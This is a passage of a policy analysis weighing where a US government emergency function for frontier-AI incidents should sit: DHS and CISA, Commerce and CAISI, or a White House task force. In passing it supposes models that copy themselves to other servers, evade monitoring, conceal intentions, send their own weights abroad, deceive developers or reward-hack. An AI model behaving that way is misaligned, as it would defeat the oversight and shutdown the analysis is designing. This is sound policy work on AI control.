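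Passage is still far from certain. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on which ideas would make it into a final law. The ideas included a kill switch, safety standards, independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting. President Trump has resisted anything he thinks could hold back the industry, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override his veto. Anyone placing the emergency function today should therefore assume that DHS has no shutdown power and may not get one before 2029.

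### What DHS already has

The case for DHS rests on its existing operations as well as the bill. The department runs a national operations centre day and night, and CISA and FEMA also have watch centres. Another agency could hire night staff fairly quickly, but it would need longer to work out whom they should wake, what they can discuss on an open line and which other agencies they must tell. CISA updated some of its procedures in November. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that new guidance sets out for staff what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond. The guidance concerns cyber and infrastructure threats, so CISA would have to adapt it for a model that is copying itself.

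DHS also knows the operators whose services would fail in an AI emergency. CISA is the lead agency for eight of the 16 sectors that the government classes as critical infrastructure, and its regional staff work with operators. In July 2026 DHS launched ANCHOR-CI, a programme that lets CISA quickly convene companies to deal with an emerging cyber threat. It replaces advisory arrangements that the administration scrapped in 2025. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, told CyberScoop in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that it was still unclear whether the new programme would work better.

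FEMA brings experience that no AI institute has. It works with every state's emergency managers and keeps supplies and contractors ready. If a shutdown order disabled a hospital network, FEMA could start helping the hospitals while CISA dealt with the developer, and both agencies would answer to the same secretary. California's lawmakers saw a similar advantage when they chose the state's Office of Emergency Services to receive incident reports from AI developers.

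The department has a legal advantage because CISA, its cyber agency, already has, or will soon have, reporting rules, subpoena power and a protected channel for sharing cyber threats. Congress could add AI powers to these rather than recreate them in another department. Secretary Markwayne Mullin made a broader version of this argument to House appropriators, according to *US to rebuild cyber agency amid rising threats*. Speaking about foreign attacks on government and business, he said, "The one that has that authority to do it is CISA."

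Combining these powers in one agency has a drawback. Under H.R. 9917, the agency that receives a company's report of its own violation could also fine the company and shut down its product. The bill keeps the company's information out of public records, but it doesn't stop DHS from using the report to support a penalty. A company that volunteers a violation is promised only that DHS will take this into account when setting the fine.

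### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

An August 2026 proposal would strengthen DHS's position without giving it a shutdown power. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that also supports the Kill Switch Act, called on the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector and make CISA the lead agency for the sector's cybersecurity. The sector would include developers, model weights, data centres, specialised chips and the platforms that deliver models to customers.

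Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the group's report with Terrence Kelly, told CyberScoop that CISA made the most sense because so many other sectors would depend on AI and CISA already coordinates across them. Designation would give AI companies access to federal services, often free, including threat intelligence and help responding to incidents.

Maksimov is mainly concerned with attacks on AI companies, such as drone strikes on data centres. In an AI emergency, the attack may instead come from the company's own model, and designation wouldn't let CISA order the company to do anything. Designation would still help, because CISA would know whom to call at each developer and which power companies or banks relied on which models.

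DHS has had trouble with this kind of analysis before. GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed the AI risk assessments that lead agencies had to produce for their sectors by January 2024. It reported in December 2024 that DHS's guidance had not led the agencies to fully measure how much harm an attack could do or how likely one was. GAO recommended that DHS update the guidance quickly.

Former DHS officials who expect some form of designation doubt that it will be easy. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary at the department, predicted a turf war over the lead role, since Commerce and Treasury have had more influence over AI policy under Trump. He noted that advocates for the space industry had also sought a designation, and that the government had struggled to agree on a lead agency. Kolasky added that the 16 existing sectors work with varying success. ANCHOR-CI offers a modest shortcut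 by letting CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, so CISA could bring in a frontier developer while the argument about a new sector continued.

The planned information-sharing centre for AI companies would give the department another way to get involved. It would be the first such centre built around a technology rather than an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Its warnings would probably cover malware, phishing and flaws in models, and the government could pass them on to hospitals or banks. Nick Andersen, now CISA's acting director, said officials were weighing a couple of options and wanted a design good enough that the industry wouldn't set up "a separate, parallel group".

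An industry centre for sharing information seems sensible, but it suits some kinds of information better than others. A developer that finds attackers using a new hacking technique has good reason to tell its peers, but it may not want competitors to know that its own model has begun evading monitoring. An emergency office inside DHS would therefore need a private reporting channel for developers as well as the shared centre.

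### What DHS lacks

CISA's experts defend networks. They can trace how an AI agent got into a server and help the owner remove it. H.R. 9917 would also have them advise on whether a model had concealed an intention, which is a research problem even for the people who train these systems. By May 2026 CISA had still not replaced the chief AI officer who left in 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. One industry source described the agency as "at the table, not in the game", and it didn't get initial access to Anthropic's Mythos when other agencies did.

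The duty to consult Commerce is presumably meant to make up for this weakness. Consultation might be enough if CAISI's testers had already examined the model and DHS officials trusted them. But if the testers disagreed with each other, CISA would need a few people of its own who could follow the dispute.

DHS also guards the border, enforces immigration law, screens air passengers and protects the president, and a secretary under political pressure will give most attention to the mission the president cares about. This has already affected CISA, some of whose staff were reassigned to immigration enforcement in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*, which cites Axios. A secretary could also reassign an AI emergency team's staff during a quiet year.

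CISA's shortage of people is the most immediate objection.

| Date | CISA's staffing | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First months of 2025 | About 1,000 people leave, nearly a third of the workforce | IBTimes UK |
| June 2026 | Mullin says CISA needs about 600 more people | *US to rebuild cyber agency amid rising threats* |
| September 2026 | About 250 prospective hires are waiting for security clearances | IBTimes UK |
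| 19 November 2026 | A congressional hearing cites nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025 | MeriTalk |
| 25 November 2026 | The White House says CISA has added more than 200 people and expects over 400 more | MeriTalk |

The November announcement is a change of direction, and the administration waived hiring limits to make it possible. But the White House didn't say how many staff CISA would have after the hiring. Even if all 400 recruits arrive and nobody else leaves, the agency will probably still be several hundred people below its January 2025 level. New recruits also can't quickly replace the experience CISA has lost. According to an internal memo from 2025, virtually all of its senior officials had left, and Mullin expected the rebuilding to take about 12 months once a new director was in place.

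The White House is recruiting people for CISA while asking Congress to shrink it. McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, cites a Congressional Research Service analysis that puts the agency's 2027 budget request at roughly $2.49 billion, $386 million below its 2025 funding. Axios reported a proposed cut of up to $707 million and as many as 766 full-time posts, apparently measured from a different starting point. Congress may well refuse, as it partly did when the administration sought to cut $495 million and lawmakers settled on a cut of about $300 million.

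The cuts have reached the services that make DHS attractive. In late August, CISA stopped offering infrastructure operators six kinds of free security assessment, which it called redundant. James Lewis, a former US cyber diplomat, told McKay that many local water utilities have about a dozen employees, one of whom handles cybersecurity in his spare time, and that they need CISA's support.

DHS's links with the states have weakened too. In a letter published in May (Senate Democrats, 2026), the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, told Mullin that DHS had no effective plan for helping state and local governments with AI-enabled hacking. He asked for a plan by 1 July that covered, among other things, how DHS would share warnings in real time and get fixes to the right system owners. He also complained that in 2025 DHS had suspended funding for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center,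 which it had designated in 2010 as the main source of round-the-clock cyber monitoring for states. Schumer opposes the administration, and DHS said it was moving to a new model of support. Still, these links would matter in an AI emergency, because a county hospital would need much the same channel for a warning about an escaped model as for one about a hacker.

CISA's standing inside the government may be harder to repair than its headcount. Trump fired its first director, Chris Krebs, in 2020 for saying publicly that the election had been secure, and a source told Axios that the president still thinks of Krebs when he hears the agency's name. CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director during Trump's second term. Trump's nominee, Michael LoSapio, had his hearing on 19 November, but Hindustan Times listed him among several nominees facing obstacles to confirmation.

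CISA was also missing from public discussion of the president's Super Intelligence Force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that experts warned that without CISA, the group could struggle in its work with infrastructure operators. CISA could have a role that wasn't announced, but a developer deciding whom to call would still notice its absence. Even before the task force existed, an industry source told Axios that companies were finding it harder to know whom at CISA to share threat intelligence with.

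CISA's shortage of money and staff is a serious objection to DHS if the function has to work this winter. Someone designing an arrangement to last twenty years might discount it, since Congress can restore a budget faster than it can write a new body of law. But the cuts are also evidence about durability, because CISA lost about a third of its workforce while its legal powers stayed largely the same. H.R. 9917 would make the shortage worse at first, because it provides no money or posts and would give CISA 90 days to write its first rules. The agency has spent more than four years on the CIRCIA rule and hasn't finished.

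### FEMA and the risk of burial in a large department

People who worry that an emergency function would lose priority within DHS can point to FEMA. It had been an independent agency since 1979, and from 1996 its director had cabinet rank. In March 2003 it became one of 22 agencies that Congress merged into DHS after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The new department's overriding priority was terrorism. FEMA's head reported to the homeland security secretary, and other offices in the department took over grants that helped states prepare for disasters. In July 2005 Secretary Michael Chertoff announced that he would move FEMA's remaining preparedness work out of the agency too.

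Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005 and killed well over 1,000 people. That evening a FEMA official, Marty Bahamonde, saw from a helicopter that floodwater was pouring through a broken levee in New Orleans, and he told FEMA's director, Michael Brown. At about the same time, the DHS operations centre was circulating preliminary reports that the levees had held. Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff flew to Atlanta the next morning for a meeting on bird flu, and did not declare an incident of national significance or put Brown in charge of the federal response until that night. Brown later told senators that he had gone straight to the White House during the storm because dealing with DHS would have wasted time.

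FEMA had the vital fact within hours, but the secretary, who held the authority, was acting on other information. Critics fear a similar failure with AI. An AI emergency team inside CISA would have to go through at least two people, the director and the secretary, before an order could go out.

FEMA performed both well and badly before and after it joined DHS, which makes it hard to blame the merger alone for the failures during Katrina. In 1992, as an independent agency, it responded so slowly to Hurricane Andrew in Florida that some members of Congress wanted to abolish it. It improved greatly in the 1990s, while still independent, under James Lee Witt, who had run Arkansas's emergency office. In 2012, as part of DHS, it won much better reviews for its work after Hurricane Sandy. Brown had little experience of disasters before he joined FEMA, many of its posts were vacant when Katrina struck,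 and state and city officials also made serious mistakes. There is no way to test how much the extra layer hurt the response.

Katrina is also weak evidence of how well DHS would judge a frontier model, because nobody disputed the nature of the emergency in New Orleans. The comparison is more useful for considering delay. Disaster relief lasts for weeks and can partly recover from a bad first day, but a model that spends that day copying itself to other servers may be impossible to recall.

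Congress responded with the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006. It kept FEMA in DHS but gave the agency back most of its preparedness work and made its administrator the president's principal adviser on emergency management. The president can bring the administrator into the cabinet during a disaster. The act requires the administrator to have experience in emergency management, and it limits the secretary's power to move FEMA's staff and functions to other work.

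These protections helped, but a determined secretary can get around them. In June 2025 Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, began requiring her personal approval for DHS contracts and grants above $100,000, including FEMA's. FEMA officials told reporters that the rule delayed search-and-rescue teams after the Texas floods that July, but Noem denied this.

H.R. 9917 gives an AI team no equivalent of the 2006 protections. It doesn't require CISA's director to know anything about frontier AI, give the director a direct line to the president during an emergency, or stop the secretary from moving AI specialists to other duties.

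## Placing it in an AI institute or the Commerce Department

The expertise that CISA lacks is mostly in the Commerce Department. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals people intend. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, many people think the small centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but that talent had little influence over the government's decisions about frontier AI in 2026.

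The centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn but remains part of NIST. Most documents about its work use the old name.

### What CAISI does now

CAISI tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. NIST (2026) told its advisory committee in March that these agreements give CAISI access to models before and after release. The developer waives its terms of service so that testers can try to jailbreak the model, or trick it into breaking its own rules. CAISI shares the results with the developer in confidence. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do.

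NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024 and had since renegotiated their terms, so all five major American developers were taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Transformer reported that Commerce removed the details of the three new agreements from its website later that month without explanation. The removal makes it harder for outsiders to check what the agreements require, though it doesn't mean that they ended.

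The tests mainly check whether AI models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons. CAISI also studies how outsiders can hijack AI agents, and it has published research on how agents cheat in evaluations. An emergency team would need to recognise such behaviour quickly. But none of the five focus areas that CAISI gave the advisory committee mentions emergencies. Two concern the adoption of American AI, at home and abroad, and the others cover competition with China, secure deployment and protection from adversaries.

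CAISI relies on the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs, for subjects outside its own expertise. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members from November 2024 as the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, DHS (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. NIST gave essentially the same list in March 2026. By May the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies, but NIST didn't name the new ones.

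The TRAINS taskforce would be useful in an emergency because it already brings together many of the people CAISI would need to call. If someone used a model to work on a pathogen, CAISI could ask biologists at the National Institutes of Health who had tested models with it before. However, the taskforce's stated goals are to organise and carry out joint testing and to pass the findings to national security agencies. CAISI chairs the taskforce, but that doesn't let it give other members orders. The published member lists don't name the FBI or FEMA, though they do include the Department of Homeland Security, which FEMA is part of.

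### The incident-response work at NIST

The AI Action Plan gave NIST, including CAISI, a job closer to emergency response, which was to work with industry to include AI in the standards, procedures and equipment of incident response teams. The equipment includes the "fly-away kits" that teams carry to a victim's site. At a workshop in May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two workstreams.

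One proposal would update existing cybersecurity practices to deal with attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model, corrupting its training data or slipping hostile instructions into text that it reads. The working definition comes from a playbook by CISA's joint programme with industry, so NIST and CISA would at least start with the same terms.

The other workstream would produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction, especially where they harm national security or public safety. Loss of control would presumably belong here, but it doesn't fit well. The listed malfunctions include reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, but not a model escaping or copying itself. The working definition also requires that AI has already caused harm, so a model that had copied itself to a stranger's server and was doing nothing yet wouldn't qualify,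 although that would be the best time to respond.

Raunak and Cihon called their talk a sketch of the problem and asked the workshop whether existing guidance was enough, so these gaps should be easy to fix. By 24 November, NIST had listed a new CAISSI publication, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. Its subject is closely related to the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test at OpenAI.

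Guidance like this could improve a response wherever the emergency function is placed. But NIST's guidelines are normally voluntary, and writing them is different work from taking emergency calls. Another presentation at the workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguished continuously sharing safety knowledge from filing a formal report with a designated government body. No federal law has yet designated such a body for AI incidents in general.

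### Proposals to build on CAISI

CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommends making CAISI the government's centre of technical expertise on AI and its interagency lead for AI risks. CNAS argues that a few companies hold most of the expertise but lack the government's knowledge of national security and the commercial incentive to manage risks to the country. It also expects voluntary information sharing to become less reliable as companies lose more by being open. It therefore recommends that the White House science office work with CAISI on a plan for mandatory testing and disclosure, in case the voluntary approach fails.

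CNAS lists the role of "interagency lead for AI risks" under situational awareness, which means spotting and understanding risks. For incident response, it recommends joint exercises, a way to review incidents afterwards and new versions of CISA's playbooks. It also recommends that the White House science office and the National Security Council lead a working group on AI and national security. So CNAS supports putting the assessment in CAISI, but it doesn't clearly support putting the whole emergency function there.

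*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, written by a policy fellow and published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a much larger "CAISI+" in Commerce, with separate directorates for evaluations, emergency response and research. By law, its director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of the council's senior committees, without relying on two superiors to pass on the warning, as an expert at DHS would have to. But presidents decide how the council's committees work, and one might resent a law that let an official several levels down in Commerce summon the cabinet.

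Much of the setup cost comes from security. Some tests require the model's weights, and storing them in a government building would attract foreign spies. The memo therefore proposes an isolated computing facility built to withstand attacks by foreign states. The facility could be small, since researchers have estimated that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough. But it would take a long time to build. The staffing plan covers research, security, policy and support, but does not separately list staff to answer calls at night.

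The memo's proposals on legal powers are cautious. It suggests that the White House study existing law and then tell Congress whether the centre needs incident reporting, subpoenas, guaranteed access to models or oversight of computing power, but it doesn't list shutdown orders among these powers.

Congress has considered smaller changes. The House science committee worked on the AI Security and Innovation Act in late June 2026, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted the broader Great American AI Act, according to Transformer.

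| Proposal | CAISI's new position | Money | Added powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Interagency lead for AI risks | "Sufficient" funding | None at first; a plan for mandatory testing in reserve |
| Federation of American Scientists | Enlarged centre with an emergency directorate | $155–275 million to set up; $67–155 million a year | Direct access to the president; others after a study |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Same place, but established in law | $20 million | None; a study of further powers and a move out of NIST |
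| Great American AI Act (draft) | Outside NIST but still in Commerce | $100 million | Licensing of the organisations that audit AI models |

The federation's memo set a target of full capacity by early 2027. At the end of 2026, CAISI still has the same $10 million a year as in mid-2025, plus a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a government technology fund. Even the committee's bill would provide less than a third of the memo's lowest estimate of annual costs. The memo's figures are rough, but they show that CAISI is far from being able to run an emergency function.

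### The 2024 Senate framework

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for preventing extreme harm from AI. It set out four options for overseeing the most powerful models but didn't choose among them: a new interagency body, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or an entirely new agency. Commerce had NIST's technical knowledge and an export-control bureau with enforcement experience, while Energy had supercomputers and decades of work on nuclear secrets.

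The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues introduced in December 2024, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to review powerful models before their release. The bill expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later, and Romney retired.

This history gives Commerce some support from both parties, but for a different job from emergency response. The senators wanted to stop the release of models that posed biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber threats. An office that reviews applications during working hours can take weeks over a decision, and it would need different staff and procedures to handle a model that was already spreading. The bill is still a useful design because it would have given the power to review models to a new office rather than to the institute that tested them by agreement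 with developers.

### How much influence the testers have

Commerce's export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 were close to a trial of this arrangement. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. Commerce formally made the decision, so the testers and the official who signed the order were in the same department. Even so, Transformer found that the tests had little effect on the outcome, which came from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

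The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. Fall succeeded him and resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director has been standing in since.

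In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. But NIST has since listed an evaluation of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. A government can publish bad news about a Chinese company more easily than about an American one, and an emergency function would have to be able to publish both.

Some of the experts may not stay in Commerce. In October the White House was planning to bring over three senior CAISI officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report relaying an article in The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear this will let politics alter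 the centre's findings, while others hope it will bring more attention and money. The best argument for placing the emergency function in Commerce is the people who work there, so the argument weakens if they leave.

A law establishing CAISI would make the centre harder to abolish and might make jobs there more attractive, but it wouldn't by itself stop a president from replacing the director or ignoring its results.

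### What Commerce could learn from its own agencies

CAISI has no operations centre and less than a third as many staff as its British counterpart. Its staff are researchers who don't expect to work night shifts. If a developer called at 3 a.m. about a model that was copying itself, somebody would have to find the right expert at home, and that expert might not have a secure line.

Commerce already runs a round-the-clock service, the National Weather Service, which issues storm warnings but doesn't order evacuations or deliver food. State and local officials order the evacuations and FEMA helps deliver the food, and they have practised acting on the forecasters' warnings for decades. CAISI could have a similar job, with a small duty team that assesses an event and warns whoever is in charge. But it would be less well equipped than the forecasters, who have satellites and a long record of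 past storms, because it often depends on the company at the centre of an emergency for its data.

NIST also has more investigative power than it is known for. After the World Trade Center collapsed, Congress passed the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, which lets NIST enter the site of a building disaster, demand records and preserve evidence. NIST used it after an apartment tower fell in Surfside, Florida, in 2021. Congress could write a similar law for AI incidents. It would be much more useful for investigating an incident afterwards than for responding in the first hours, because these investigations take years. The law would also need exceptions for incidents involving models that CAISI had tested beforehand.

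A harder objection is that Commerce exists to promote American business, and CAISI's work on adoption is part of that. An official who has spent the year helping an AI company sell abroad may hesitate to tell the president that its product is dangerous. Congress faced a comparable conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and split the commission in 1974. According to Transformer, similar worries have led some lawmakers to consider moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State Department. Those departments have their own interests in AI, so moving CAISI there would create a different conflict.

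### The bureau that can enforce

The Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control arm, has the enforcement powers that NIST lacks. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it decides which sensitive goods and technologies need a licence before they go abroad. Its agents investigate violations, and serious cases can lead to prison sentences. The bureau can also tell a company by letter that a particular product now needs a licence, which is much faster than writing a general rule. The act exempts the bureau's decisions from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review.

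Export law can also apply within the United States, where sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export to that person's country. This helps explain why controls aimed at foreigners led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone.

In an emergency, the bureau would be most useful if someone was trying to move a model's weights abroad or give a foreign group access to them. It would be much less useful against a model that had escaped into an American data centre, because a licence requirement restricts exports and doesn't oblige an engineer to switch off a server. If an AI system sent its own weights to another country, the bureau could investigate the developer only after the copy had left.

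The policy has also been unstable. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers don't publish the weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. If Congress wanted Commerce to direct containment, it would do better to write a separate shutdown power that specifies when it applies and how cases reach court than to stretch export law again.

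### Whether the tester should hold the off switch

Suppose an AI company notices a model behaving oddly in training. At present it can give the model to CAISI, with the safeguards off, and ask for a second opinion. If CAISI's director could also order the model shut down, the company's lawyers would want to know about the problem before CAISI did. They might delay contacting CAISI until engineers had tried a fix, or offer it a version less likely to cause alarm.

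Air safety offers some evidence for this worry. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, set up a scheme for people to report dangerous mistakes. Pilots feared that their reports would be used against them, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA has no power over licences, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. The scheme still receives many reports every year.

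The reply is that CAISI's access is fragile anyway. An AI company can withhold a model, give the testers too little time or let an agreement lapse. Anthropic and OpenAI are also promoting independent evaluation firms, whose access the companies can limit. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would play if the companies hire their own evaluators. An emergency function that depends on companies' goodwill could lose access to a model when the company has the most to hide.

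The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows that a regulator can get good access without goodwill from the companies it regulates. It keeps inspectors at every operating nuclear plant and can order a reactor to shut down. The law requires operators to let the inspectors in, and the inspectors can examine pumps and records even if the operator is unwilling to talk.

Anthropic's dealings with the government suggest that some cooperation can survive coercion. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over autonomous weapons. Anthropic had two lawsuits pending over its conflict with the government when the renegotiated testing agreement became public in May, so it evidently treated CAISI differently from the Pentagon. The June export controls tested this cooperation more severely because they came from CAISI's own department. Transformer's sources said CAISI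 was still testing frontier models afterwards, but continued testing doesn't show how candid any company was being.

Both sides are partly right because they have different evidence in mind. A legal right of access would work well for evidence that investigators can inspect, such as weights and activity logs. It would work less well for an engineer's suspicion that a model has started hiding something, because nobody can demand a report of a worry they don't know about. In aviation, the FAA can inspect airlines without their consent, while NASA collects voluntary, confidential reports. Congress could likewise give CAISI a right to see models and logs in an emergency, bar the use of voluntary reports as grounds for fines, and leave shutdown orders to another body.

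Separating the two jobs also gives someone a chance to catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June executive order for letting the NSA director both set the classified standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. The article proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments while government agencies make the final decision, though it accepts that this would take more time and money. The extra review seems reasonable for a model awaiting release but could be too slow for one that is spreading, so the outside experts would have to examine the testing methods beforehand.

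Dividing the work between CAISI and the export-control bureau would only partly separate it, because their chiefs, though different, both answer to the Commerce secretary. A developer deciding whether to call early would have to trust that what it told the testers wouldn't reach the secretary as grounds for an order. Congress could write that protection into law, with an exception for immediate danger. The exception would have to be narrow enough that companies still called, but broad enough for CAISI to pass on a warning about a model that was already out.

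## Placing it in the White House or an interagency body

If CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, judged a model dangerous and the homeland security secretary disagreed, neither could overrule the other. Only the president outranks both departments. This is the main argument for running the emergency function from the White House or from a body it convenes. The president's staff can also bring in the Pentagon, the FBI and the Energy Department without negotiating an agreement with each. But the staff includes few technical experts and has almost no legal powers of its own.

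### Four designs and what each can order

A White House coordinator is a single official, usually with a small office, who speaks for the president on one subject. A task force of principals is a committee of cabinet members and agency heads. A temporary incident team brings together officials from several agencies for one event and then disbands. A permanent joint centre has its own director and premises, and agencies lend it staff who work together every day.

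| Design | Example | What it can order | What it can only request |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House coordinator | National Cyber Director | Work by the coordinator's own staff | Action by any department or company |
| Task force of principals | Super Intelligence Force | Action by each member's own department | Action by other departments and by companies |
| Temporary incident team | Unified coordination group for a cyber incident | Nothing as a group; members keep their agencies' powers | Anything outside those powers |
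| Permanent joint centre | National Counterterrorism Center | Its own analysis, plus whatever its statute adds | Operations by the agencies that lend it staff |

The president can turn a request to a department into an order and can fire a secretary who refuses. He can't order a private company to act unless a statute lets him. He could delegate an emergency power, such as freezing foreign assets, to a task force member who heads a department, but that member would have to sign the order alone. So none of the four designs fills the gap in existing law on shutdown orders.

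### What the White House did in 2026

The White House began the year with a coordinator already in place, the national cyber director. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 to be the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. When it became clear in the spring that Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, the director, Sean Cairncross, helped lead the response, talking to AI companies and working closely with Marco Rubio, who was both national security adviser and secretary of state.

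Senators had doubted that Cairncross was right for the job. He had been a senior official at the Republican National Committee, and he told them in writing that he had no technical cybersecurity background. IBTimes UK's *Who Is Sean Cairncross?* (2026) reports that he instead offered his management experience and his ability to work with specialists. The Senate confirmed him by 59 votes to 35 in August 2025. His argument was reasonable for a coordinator, whose job is mostly to get departments to cooperate, but weaker for someone who might have to decide at short notice whether a developer's account of its own model made sense.

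Executive Order 14409 followed on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May after inviting AI executives to the signing. The Federal Register text shows how little a coordinator controls. It makes the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and DHS (through CISA) jointly responsible for the voluntary scheme for testing new models. They must consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department. The order doesn't name anyone to settle disagreements among the three lead departments, and every agency keeps its legal authority. The six offices can probably agree on a testing scheme in 60 days, but the order has no procedure for dealing with a model that escapes.

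The order did create one standing body that could help in an emergency. It told the Treasury secretary to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators, to find software flaws and coordinate patches. The White House announced the clearinghouse in mid-July, about two weeks late, under the name Gold Eagle. By then the White House was leading the project with the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon, according to *Trump Administration Launches AI Cybersecurity Collaboration to Protect Critical Infrastructure* (Bordoloi, 2026). The clearinghouse had already begun to collect and rank reports of flaws. It also included developers of open-source AI, though Cairncross didn't say which, according to *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Insurance Journal, 2026).

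Gold Eagle gives the government a list of people to call at AI companies, banks and utilities. If an escaped model were breaking into servers through an unknown flaw, the clearinghouse could help get a patch to the servers' owners. It would do little against a model that had stolen a password or was deceiving its own developer, because there would be no software flaw to patch.

On 29 September, leading AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, external audits and regular discussions of safety standards, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. Internal controls could prevent some emergencies, and auditors could discover that a company's off switch doesn't work. But a company could ignore the accord during an emergency without breaking any law.

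### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force five days later and presented it as a sequel to the accord. Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and David Sacks, the former AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as outside participants. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as a member.

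These people could get almost any department to act, and Kupor could speed up the hiring of experts. But the task force's job, as press reports describe its charter, is to study the problem. It has 120 days to report to the president, so its report is due about 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement. Its subjects include risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, water and emergency services, as well as biosecurity, civil liberties and the possible costs of excessive regulation.

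Under its charter, the task force will consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass their safeguards. It will also review how companies report incidents now and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. If the task force keeps to that limit, it can improve coordination but can't propose the missing shutdown power. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress.

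The task force also has a promotional mission. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* quotes Trump's announcement that it will "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Lawmakers have worried about a similar conflict of missions in the Commerce Department, and moving the function to the White House wouldn't remove it. Developers may also be reluctant to tell the task force about a dangerous model because its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, who can investigate companies for misleading their customers.

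### The outages and the change of leadership

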